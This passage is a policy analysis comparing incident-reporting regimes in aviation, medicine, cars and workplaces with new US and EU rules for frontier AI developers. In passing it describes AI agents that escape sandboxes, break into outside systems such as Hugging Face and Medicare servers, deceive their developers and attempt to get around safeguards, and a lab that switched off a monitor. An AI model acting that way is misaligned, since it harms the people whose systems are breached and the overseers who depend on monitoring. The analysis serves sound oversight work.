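The words "should have" matter, because they prevent a pilot from gaining time by not checking his flight records.

The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA sends accident reports to the FAA and the accident investigators, and crime reports to the FAA and the Justice Department, with the names still on them. ASRS is therefore mainly a system for near misses and small violations. The American AI laws cover almost the opposite range.

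Boldmethod, a pilot training site, puts the total at more than 1.5 million reports since the system began in 1976, or at least 30,000 a year on average. This shows that many people will describe their own mistakes if the conditions are right, but the share they report is unknown because nobody knows how many mistakes occur.

The waiver also encourages some reports more than others. It is most valuable to a pilot who expects the FAA to find out anyway, perhaps because a controller saw him on radar. A pilot who is sure nobody noticed doesn't need a waiver, and reports only if he wants others to learn from the mistake. Immunity has the same limitation as a lower fine for companies that confess.

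### Hospitals and doctors

Nurses and doctors rarely lose money when an incident becomes known, at least not in the way an AI developer might by losing an investor. If fear of commercial losses were the main cause of under-reporting, under-reporting should be fairly uncommon in medicine.

US hospitals' incident reporting systems missed most of the harm found in a 2008 sample of patients. Inspectors working for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed the medical records of a national sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, listed the cases in which care had harmed them, and asked the hospitals for their own incident reports. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that hospitals had recorded only 14% of these events in their reporting systems. Hospital managers said that staff hadn't seen 61%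 of the events as reportable, and that the remaining 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but hadn't in this case. Even if staff had reported all of that 25%, the systems would have captured only 39% of the events.

The inspectors repeated the exercise with 770 patients discharged in October 2018, who had suffered 299 harm events. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had failed to capture 49% of the 266, and that the inspectors couldn't tell for another 16%. This leaves 94 events, or 35%, that hospitals had definitely captured.

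That is much higher than 14%, but the earlier figure covered only incident reports. The 2025 study also counted events that hospitals had found in other ways, such as by reviewing medical records and monitoring patients in real time. Hospitals may have become better at capturing harm, but comparing the two studies can't show by how much.

When hospitals failed to capture a harm event, staff most often said they hadn't considered it harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of these gaps to narrow definitions of harm. Hospitals apparently missed these events because staff didn't recognize them as harm, so no one got as far as deciding whether to tell an outsider.

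Hospitals also failed to report some events that they had recognised. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, but they reported five. With so few cases, the true reporting rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 62%. If the same proportion of the 172 events that hospitals did not capture were also reportable, hospitals would have reported about five out of 42, or 12%.

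Hospitals don't seem to learn much from the events they capture, either. The inspectors had enough information to tell what happened after 48 of these events. Hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. A nurse who has filled in several forms without seeing any result might reasonably stop reporting.

Doctors report an even smaller share of their patients' harmful reactions to drugs. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reported reactions with those detected in other ways. According to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, they found that the median share that went unreported was 94% across 43 estimates, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

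A doctor who prescribes a drug made by somebody else has little commercial reason to protect it. She may still be unsure whether the drug or the illness caused a patient's rash, and she may worry that a report would make her look careless. Many reactions are also so mild and well known that a busy doctor would see no point in reporting them. But in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%.

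In toxic epidermal necrolysis, large areas of a patient's skin die and peel off, so no doctor would consider it too mild to report. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of only 4%, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review describes 81 patients with severe skin reactions at an Australian hospital centre, where staff had reported 71.6% of the cases. The review doesn't explain the difference, but the Australian result suggests that rates as low as Canada's aren't inevitable.

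Commercial motives can also distort reporting. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported. But reporting rates can be very low without any such motive. An AI law that removed every financial reason not to report could still leave most events unreported if engineers didn't recognise them or saw no use in reporting them.

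### Device makers and the 30-day deadline

The closest evidence on how companies treat a fixed deadline comes from medical devices. An American manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in certain ways. Alexander Everhart and colleagues compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report.

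Their sample had 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

| When the FDA received the report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
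| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

According to BMJ Group's summary, manufacturers failed to submit more than 1.2 million reports by the deadline. That figure makes sense only if it includes the undated reports, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports are known to have been late, or 16% of those with usable dates.

Two thirds of the late reports arrived after more than 180 days. Delays that long suggest a problem other than slow paperwork, such as a backlog or a category of event that the company hadn't been treating as reportable. If slow paperwork were the main cause, most late reports would probably arrive soon after the deadline. Everhart and colleagues couldn't determine why manufacturers reported late.

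Late reports were also very concentrated. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of them, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). Everhart and colleagues infer that companies can meet the deadline and that the FDA could achieve a lot by targeting a few offenders. They suggest warning letters and a public list of manufacturers with many late reports.

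BD, which makes infusion pumps, was one of the companies with the most late reports. It told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a search of two million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, not from customer complaints that it had put aside. If so, many of the late reports exist only because BD checked its old records, much as OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its old logs. BD has an interest in describing it this way, and the inspection seems to have prompted the search. Even so, ranking companies by their late reports would make a company that searched its old records look worse than one that didn't.

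Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because of crumbling foam, and journalists later found that it had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before notifying the FDA.

The study covers only reports that reached the FDA, so it can't show how many events manufacturers never reported. Unless companies report every device failure, the share they report on time must be lower than 71%. The study also relies on manufacturers to state honestly when they learned of an event. A company that wants to look punctual can write a later date or leave the field blank, and almost one report in six had no valid date.

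### Car makers and the meaning of "notice"

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes of robotaxis and of cars with advanced driver assistance, which steer and brake but need a human to pay attention. A company must report a crash quickly, without having to decide whether the software caused it, if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and the result was serious, for example because someone died or went to hospital, or an airbag opened.

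The reporting period starts when the company has "notice", which NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines broadly. Notice can come from any source, including a newspaper article or a customer's complaint, whether or not the company has verified the facts. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off a decision.

A company can still avoid receiving notice, as two fatal crashes of Ford cars with the BlueCruise assistance system show. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed the data collection programme to transmit crash information. It learned of a crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later when federal investigators called, according to Consumer Reports (2026). Ford may have complied with the deadline in both cases, because it had no notice until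 then.

In its report on the two crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed manufacturers' inadequate awareness of crashes as a safety problem and called it a gap in federal oversight (NTSB, 2026). It recommended that NHTSA require new cars with these systems to alert their manufacturer to any reportable crash. Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that can technically receive the data to be required to identify crashes.

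This gap also makes manufacturers hard to compare. The NTSB found that they differed in how many incidents they reported and in where their information came from. A car maker whose vehicles automatically send crash data may report hundreds of crashes that a competitor with the same safety record wouldn't know about. Ranking the two by number of reports would make the first company's cars look more dangerous.

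In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed its crash reporting rules. The new order replaced the one-day deadline for severe crashes and a separate ten-day requirement with a single five-day deadline (Mayer Brown, 2025). It also added a damage threshold for minor robotaxi crashes and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

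Companies with no crashes no longer have to file a monthly report confirming this. The reports were tedious, but without them a company can hide a crash by filing nothing, whereas before it had to make a false written statement every month.

NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours to prepare, half of that an engineer's time and the rest split between managers and a lawyer. It expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year from around 110 companies. These reports are simpler than an account of an AI agent's motives would be, but they show that a government can run a broad mandatory reporting system for new technology without requiring much work for each report.

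A company can owe up to $27,874 per violation for each day a report is late, so a single report 200 days late could cost about $5.6 million. The cap for a related series of violations is about $139 million. Cruise paid the same agency much less, $1.5 million, for incomplete crash reports.

An inquiry into Tesla may show how seriously NHTSA treats late reports. The agency opened it in August 2025 because numerous Tesla reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes (Shepardson, 2025). Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection (Carrier Management, 2025).

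A month later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 120 reports that might have been late. The agency asked Tesla when it had first received notice of each crash and what every relevant employee had done to discover it. Many of the report numbers run in sequence, which is consistent with Tesla having filed the reports in batches. For some reports, Tesla had given "Internal Data Process Review" as its source of notice.

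Whether Tesla broke the rule depends on when it learned of each crash, which the crash dates don't show. Suppose a crash happened on 1 March and Tesla reported it on 1 September. The report was on time if faulty equipment in the car kept the data from reaching Tesla until 29 August, but almost six months late if an employee saw the data on 2 March. The letter mentions preliminary signs of communication faults in some vehicles, so faulty equipment may explain at least some of the delays. NHTSA had to ask for the dates of notice because only Tesla knew them.

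More seriously, according to the letter, NHTSA had also received information that customers had told Tesla, through complaints and warranty claims, about crashes that Tesla may never have reported. Those customers are the kind of second source researchers need, but their complaints go to the company rather than the regulator.

At least one delay may have mattered for safety. In a separate investigation into whether Tesla's cars detect poor visibility, NHTSA recorded that a fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023 and that Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. Tesla began developing an update to the relevant software the next day. The two events seem related, though the timing doesn't prove that an earlier report would have led to an earlier update.

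### The 24-hour rule for workplace injuries

American employers have one of the shortest reporting deadlines anywhere. Since January 2015, they have had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 24 hours if an accident at work puts an employee in hospital or causes the loss of a limb, a finger or an eye. They have eight hours to report a death. Before 2015, they had to report hospital admissions only if an accident put at least three workers in hospital.

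OSHA received 10,388 reports of severe injuries in 2015, according to its evaluation, *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2016). But the agency estimated, partly from several states' compensation claims, that employers might be failing to report half or more of all severe injuries. The Labor Department's inspector general repeated that estimate in 2018.

The estimate is rough because compensation rules differ between states and not every claim for a lost fingertip meets OSHA's definition of an amputation. But amputations are much easier to recognise than deception by an AI model.

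Some of these employers were probably hiding injuries, but ignorance likely explains many of the missing reports. Most of the reports came from large employers, and OSHA suspected that smaller ones didn't know about the new rule. Frontier AI developers have lawyers who track new laws, so ignorance should be less of a problem for them.

The maximum fine for failing to report was $16,550 in 2025, which is small compared with what a serious accident can cost an employer in claims and lost production. OSHA made reporting less frightening by answering most reports with a request to investigate and fix the hazard, without sending an inspector.

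### Comparing the regimes

The entries for outside detection in this table are rough judgements. The rest summarises the evidence above.

| Regime | Penalty for not reporting | Protection for those who report | Would outsiders find out? | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' mistakes (ASRS) | None, voluntary | Anonymity and a waiver of some penalties | Often, near air traffic control | Unknown |
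| Wildlife strikes | None, voluntary | Hardly needed | Rarely, unless the aircraft is damaged | 47% |
| Patient harm in hospitals | Depends on Medicare and state rules | Varies | Rarely | 5 of 15 events that hospitals had captured and had to report |
| Drug reactions | Usually none for doctors | Varies | Rarely | Median of 6% |
| Medical devices | FDA enforcement, which Everhart and colleagues want strengthened | No general waiver | Sometimes, through patients and hospitals | Unknown, but 71% of filed reports were on time |
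| Automated driving | Up to $27,874 a day | Companies may ask to keep the narrative confidential | Usually for serious crashes, less often for the software's role | Unknown |
| Severe workplace injuries | Up to $16,550 | Often no inspection | Sometimes, through compensation claims | Perhaps half or less |

The second and last columns alone don't show that penalties are useless, even though people report wildlife strikes voluntarily at a higher rate than hospitals report events they are legally required to report. Nobody blames a pilot for hitting a goose, whereas a hospital that reports a botched operation may be describing its own negligence. Pilots also know when they have hit a large bird, while hospital staff often don't know that they have harmed a patient. Either of these differences could explain the gap on its own.

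The percentages don't measure the same thing either. The hospital figure covers only events the hospital had already captured, so it leaves out everything staff missed. The drug figure includes reactions doctors never connected to a drug. If researchers had measured wildlife strikes by examining every aircraft for traces of blood, the 47% might have been much lower.

The evidence is mixed on whether people report severe incidents more reliably than minor ones. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. Device makers reported 7% of deaths late, compared with 14% of malfunctions. However, MedTech Dive reports that companies often classify deaths as injuries or malfunctions, which makes the figure for deaths less reliable. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for the riskiest class of device and only 6.9% for the least risky.

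The reporting rules for workplace injuries and medical devices are the closest matches to the AI laws, because both require a company to report its own failures to a government agency by a fixed date. The workplace figure suggests that perhaps half of such failures go unreported, even when they are obvious. The device figures suggest that most companies that report do so on time, and that a few companies account for most of the delays. There are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers, so a few slow companies could make up a large part of the industry.

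Researchers could learn more from a single regime that changed one rule and kept the rest the same. NHTSA's order doesn't provide that test, because the agency changed the damage threshold, the treatment of duplicate reports and the monthly confirmations on the same day that it extended the deadline for severe crashes from one day to five. The number of automated cars on the road also kept growing. If reports fell after June 2025, researchers couldn't tell how much of the fall came from the longer deadline.

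## What makes firms report

Whether a developer reports an incident depends on how much it would lose by reporting, how likely a hidden incident is to be discovered, and how much it would lose if that happened. Lawmakers can change all three. In the earlier invented example, a lab lost $200 million by reporting an incident publicly and about $50 million, on average, by hiding it. To make that lab report, a law has to eliminate the difference of about $150 million.

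### Fines

A fine raises the cost of getting caught. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives California's limit, and a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI gives New York's.

| Law | Maximum fine for not reporting | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Large frontier developers |
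| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Providers of general-purpose models |

For a developer raising $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01% of the round. If news of an incident made investors pay 1% less, the developer would lose $100 million.

A large developer that hides an incident could break two duties, because California, New York and Illinois can also fine it for not following its own safety framework. If courts counted the framework breach as a later violation, the combined fines could reach $2 million in California and $4 million each in New York and Illinois. The total of $10 million is far below the $750 million fine needed to make the lab in the example report.

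European fines can be much larger. The maximum of 3% of revenue would be about $138 million for Anthropic, based on its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, and $750 million for a developer with $25 billion in revenue. But European regulators have seldom used their existing power to impose large fines for late data breach reports, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a developer should expect to pay.

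The main objection to heavier fines is that they discourage firms from looking for incidents and those that have missed the deadline from coming forward. Daily fines partly address the second problem. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran, would allow fines of up to $2 million per violation and treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence. A firm that hid an incident for a year could owe $730 million, and one that is already late would save up to $2 million by reporting today instead of tomorrow.

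Daily fines still leave two problems. The bill allows seven days for a report, so a lab that waits four weeks for a funding round to close would be 21 days late and owe at most $42 million, far less than the $140 million it saved by waiting in the earlier example. And a firm that is already 200 days late could owe $400 million if it confesses, which gives it a strong reason to stay silent. The bill requires the Commerce Department to consider good-faith efforts to comply when it sets a fine, but doesn't guarantee leniency for a firm that comes forward late.

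### Credit for coming forward

A safe harbour reduces the cost of reporting by waiving some or all penalties for firms that report promptly. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run one since 1995. Under its audit policy, a company can get a reduced penalty if it discovers its own violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. The EPA waives the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the violation if the company found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, and cuts that part by 75% if the company found it by chance. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

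A larger penalty discount for problems that a company finds through its own routine monitoring gives it a reason to look for them. An AI law could copy this by waiving penalties in full only for incidents that a lab finds that way.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that regulators shifted enforcement effort away from companies that reported themselves under the EPA's policy, and that these companies' compliance and environmental performance improved. The lighter treatment therefore seems to have been justified. However, companies chose whether to take part, and those already planning to improve may have been the most willing.

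*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by the same researchers, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This suggests that leniency works best alongside a real threat of enforcement. But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, found that the violations companies disclosed under the policy were typically minor. Listed companies likewise volunteer mild cyberattacks and withhold severe ones.

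California's law doesn't promise lower fines for prompt reporting, although fines depend on the severity of the violation. Adding such a discount would do little to encourage reporting, because most of the cost of reporting comes from investors, customers and lawsuits. The EU could offer a larger discount, since it can fine developers much more for failing to manage risks.

Critics of safe harbours say they let firms be forgiven for dangerous conduct just by filing a form. The EPA's exclusions are a reasonable answer to this for ordinary violations. They are less helpful in AI because the states mostly require reports of incidents that injured someone, so a safe harbour that excluded serious harm would cover few reportable incidents other than those involving deception.

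### Keeping reports from the public

Confidentiality can reduce the harm a firm suffers from reporting much more than a waived fine can, because it limits what investors and customers learn. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from public records laws. The public instead gets anonymised totals in yearly reports, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

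Anonymity will be hard to maintain because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. If California's summary mentioned one incident in which a lab lost control of a model and someone was injured, journalists would have a short list of labs to call. The state could publish only the number of incidents, but other labs couldn't learn from that how to prevent the next one.

Officials may also share reports with other parts of government. California allows its attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services to pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's exemption continues to apply whichever government body receives a report, according to IRMI. But legal exemptions don't prevent leaks. In the earlier example, the lab reported only if doing so raised the chance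 of publicity by less than about five percentage points. If each office that received the report had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the lab would report only if six or fewer offices received it.

Arnold and Llerena want governments to share reports more widely, because a report that stays in a state agency with little authority burdens the developer and achieves almost nothing. They point out that after the Hugging Face break-in, many of the most useful questions came from academics, bloggers and employees of rival labs, none of whom would have seen a confidential report. They also want governments to warn companies that use vulnerable software.

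The state could remove part of this conflict by publishing faults without naming the lab. For example, an agency could describe the flaw that let an agent out of its sandbox and how to close it. That would help other labs and still spare the firm most of the publicity. It would help customers deciding whom to trust and voters deciding whether the industry needs stricter rules less, because they have a legitimate interest in knowing which firm was involved.

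A lack of confidentiality is also unfair to companies that disclose. Arnold and Llerena observe that while disclosure is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A confidential reporting duty that applies to every company removes some of that disadvantage.

### Keeping reports out of court

Even a confidential report can be used in court if the victim's lawyers demand it. Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer that filed it. Lawyers also couldn't obtain it through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other. Federal, state and local governments couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

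There are three exceptions. Agencies could use a report to prevent or reduce a danger, the Commerce Department could use it to enforce the reporting rules, and anyone could still hold the developer liable using information they obtained independently.

Under these rules, the lab in the earlier example, which let a manager switch off a slow monitor, could put that finding in its report. The victim's lawyers could still question the manager and demand her emails, because those existed before the report. But they would lose a document identifying which manager to question.

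The case for limiting how reports can be used against those who file them rests mainly on aviation, where pilots file at least 30,000 reports a year under a scheme that keeps them from the regulator. CIRCIA, the 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, contains similar protections. But neither shows how much an AI developer would add to its report if it no longer feared a lawsuit.

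Moran's limits could considerably weaken public accountability. If an agency learned from a report that a lab's monitoring was dangerously poor, it could act against the immediate danger but would struggle to fine the lab for the same failure. It would first have to find the evidence elsewhere and, if the lab objected, show that the report hadn't led it there. A lab that expected an investigation might even file a very thorough report in the hope of making evidence found later look tainted.

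Lawyers may also try to widen the protection. A forensic study is protected if it is written only for the report, but not if engineers also use it to repair the sandbox. That gives the lab a reason to withhold the best account of what went wrong from its engineers.

A narrower rule would protect the account in the report but let regulators use the facts. The lab's own words couldn't be used in court, but an inspector who read about the disabled monitor could check whether it was back on. The lab would be less candid under this rule than under Moran's, but probably more candid than under the Illinois law, which sends the report straight to the attorney general.

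### Employees

The probability of detection depends heavily on employees, because they may be the only witnesses to an incident that stays inside a lab. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how one employee, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million of his vested shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

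Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them. Those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but most of the dangers that worried the group came from conduct that was legal.

A reporting duty partly solves this problem. Once a firm must report an incident, hiding it is illegal, so an employee who reveals it is reporting a violation. California's law preserves every employee's general right to report violations, alongside its special protections. If an incident falls outside the legal definition, employees depend more on those special protections, which cover only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Even those staff need reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. A software engineer who sees an agent break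 into another company doesn't have these special protections unless managing such risks is part of her job.

The special protections also apply only when an employee tells the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, so they don't cover disclosures to journalists or victims.

California makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee only has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters because an employer's motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues mention an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with it, and outsiders can't tell whether that is true.

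Illinois has adopted much of California's approach, including an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates for the person who complained. Gluck notes that New York's act doesn't address whistleblowers.

None of this compensates an employee for lost shares or a damaged career. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and some evidence suggests that payment works. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though health care also differs from other industries in other ways.

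The state AI fines are too small to pay for such rewards. Even 30% of a $1 million fine is $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo put at risk. A state that wanted to pay whistleblowers would need larger fines or a separate fund.

A common objection is that stronger protections encourage firms to tell fewer employees about incidents. A lab might restrict its investigation to three people and a lawyer. That would make leaks less likely, but the lab would take longer to fix the fault if its engineers didn't know about it. Restricting the investigation could still benefit a lab that has already contained the incident.

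### Outsiders, auditors and logs

Victims and researchers exposed several of the 2026 incidents. All three states will accept incident reports from the public, but the laws only require agencies to review reports from developers, and reviewing the others is optional. The form is also a bad fit for outsiders, because they have to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Hugging Face could have described the attack on its servers, but it couldn't have known whether the agents had deceived their developer.

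A better form would ask outsiders only what they saw and when. The agency could then ask the likely developers whether the agent was theirs. A developer that falsely denied it would risk a penalty for making a false statement, which is riskier than staying silent.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while letting government check their claims. It says the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. So far, California's incident reporting rules cover disclosure by companies in much more detail than how the government will check it.

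Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says California and New York have no such requirement. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

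The audit covers the law's safety framework requirements, not its section on incident reports, so an auditor doesn't have to search for incidents that the lab failed to report. But the framework must describe how the lab identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the lab has to follow it. An auditor who found 40 serious alerts that nobody had investigated could record that as a deviation from the framework. A lab could make this check nearly worthless by writing a vague framework.

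The lab also chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who finds embarrassing problems may not be rehired next year, even though this year's fee is safe. Arthur Andersen was formally independent of its clients too. A state could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself, or by making the lab keep the same one for several years.

Auditors and inspectors can only find what the lab has kept. California requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but its law has no rule for agents' logs. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching old records, up to 54 days after it happened. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would probably never have found the break-in, and it would not have broken any reporting rule.

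Storage would be a modest expense. At about 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, the 50 petabytes that OpenAI is searching would cost $1 million a month to keep, which is what the search itself costs every two days. Privacy is a more serious objection, because logs can contain customers' conversations. A rule could avoid most of this problem by covering only tests and internal use, where agents escaped in 2026.

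### Contracts

Customers and cloud providers can require developers by contract to tell them about incidents. A hospital that buys an AI agent might require notice within 72 hours of any incident involving the same model, and the right to end the contract if the developer hides one. Such terms give developers a financial reason not to hide incidents, without any new law. One of Anthropic's two largest customers might want this right, and losing a customer worth $550 million a year would cost a developer far more than any state fine.

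A contract can also cover events that the legal definitions leave out, and the warning goes to someone who can use it. The GDPR already imposes a similar duty. A company that processes data for a client must tell the client about a breach without undue delay, so that the client can meet its own 72-hour deadline.

Small customers have little power to negotiate such terms, and a partner that owns shares in the developer may prefer not to know. Governments could instead include such terms in their own purchasing contracts. A larger problem is that notifying customers undermines confidentiality. A developer that has to tell 200 customers about an incident has in effect published it, so these contracts make both reporting and hiding an incident more damaging to the developer.

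Contracts may be most useful for incidents that affect the partner directly. A cloud provider needs to know that an agent has copied its passwords, but a hospital in another country probably doesn't.

### Reports on a schedule

When a lab files reports only after something has gone wrong, the filing itself reveals that there was an incident. A reporter can learn of it from an employee who says only that the lab has just sent something to Albany. The same tip would not reveal an incident if every lab filed every quarter, so a regular schedule by itself makes it less risky for labs to be honest.

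Quarterly statements would also make it harder for labs to stay silent about incidents, because a lab hiding one would have to lie in writing. American regulators required similar monthly confirmations from car makers until 2025. A dozen AI developers would file 48 short statements a year in total.

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months by default. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, but in New York the office has to agree. A developer that has made no assessments has nothing to send, and it doesn't have to confirm that no incidents occurred.

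Quarterly reports come too late to warn anyone, since an incident that happens at a random time in the quarter is reported six or seven weeks later on average. Periodic reports work better as a supplement to urgent ones, covering near misses and incidents that weren't reported under the urgent rules. They can also list incidents that the lab reported earlier, so that an agency can check whether each report arrived on time.

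### Congress and the White House

Congress has at least four relevant proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. Moran's bill, the only one devoted to incident reports, was introduced on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

Apart from its court protections, the bill improves on the state laws. Its seven-day deadline starts when the developer knows or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Developers must send further reports as they learn more, and each report must say when the developer discovered the problem, so that regulators can tell whether it is late. The bill covers attempts by a model to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, even if nobody is injured, and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

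This trigger could be too wide. It includes behaviour suggesting that a model is *attempting* to get around safeguards, which models often do. It excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, but only if the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in real use. A lab could need more than seven days to decide whether it does.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since the summer. Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies the states' definition of a critical safety incident but removes the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause injury. Removing that requirement would probably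 have been enough to make the Hugging Face break-in reportable.

The bill also counted a developer as large if, over three years, it had only $50 million in revenue but had spent $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded lab with almost no customers could therefore face yearly audits under the bill but be exempt from them in Illinois, where the revenue threshold is $500 million. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that smaller frontier developers would still have had to report incidents, and that the bill would have overridden some state law.

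Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, that it sets no binding federal safety standards, and that it leaves stronger state laws in place. The paper compares it with two newer proposals. Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline for AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have followed it with a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act.

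| Proposal | Latest step | Main tool | Likely effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in June | Protected reports within seven days, with daily fines | Cheaper to report, more expensive to hide |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version | Independent verification organisations | Hidden incidents more likely to come out |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Government approval before release | Much more to lose if caught hiding |
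| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm to third parties | Hidden incidents much more likely to come out, but incidents also cost more |

The last column is an inference from how each tool works. Approval before release could be especially powerful, because a regulator that caught a lab hiding an incident could delay the lab's next model. If that delay cost the lab $1 billion, hiding the incident in the example would cost $250 million on average, compared with $200 million for reporting it. But a lab might also fear that an honest report would delay its model, so the regulator would have to treat labs that report incidents very differently from labs that hide them.

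Liability can make concealment more attractive. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If this added $100 million to what the lab lost when its incident became known, reporting would cost $300 million and hiding about $70 million, widening the gap from $150 million to $230 million. The bill's evaluators could make reporting cheaper than hiding, but only if they raised the chance of discovery above about 85%. Liability compensates victims and encourages care, but it needs to be paired with strong outside detection.

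Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills they compare, but say its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Congress may also take some time to pass it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

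The White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and it plans a federal channel for incident reports. The developers' commitments are voluntary, so a company that ignored the channel would probably not be fined.

State law could give the channel some legal force. California and New York may designate federal rules or guidance with reporting standards at least as strict as their own. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead of the state's, but violating that standard would violate state law. New York would still require the developer to send it a copy of each report at the same time. Morrison Foerster points out that Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it includes independent audits.

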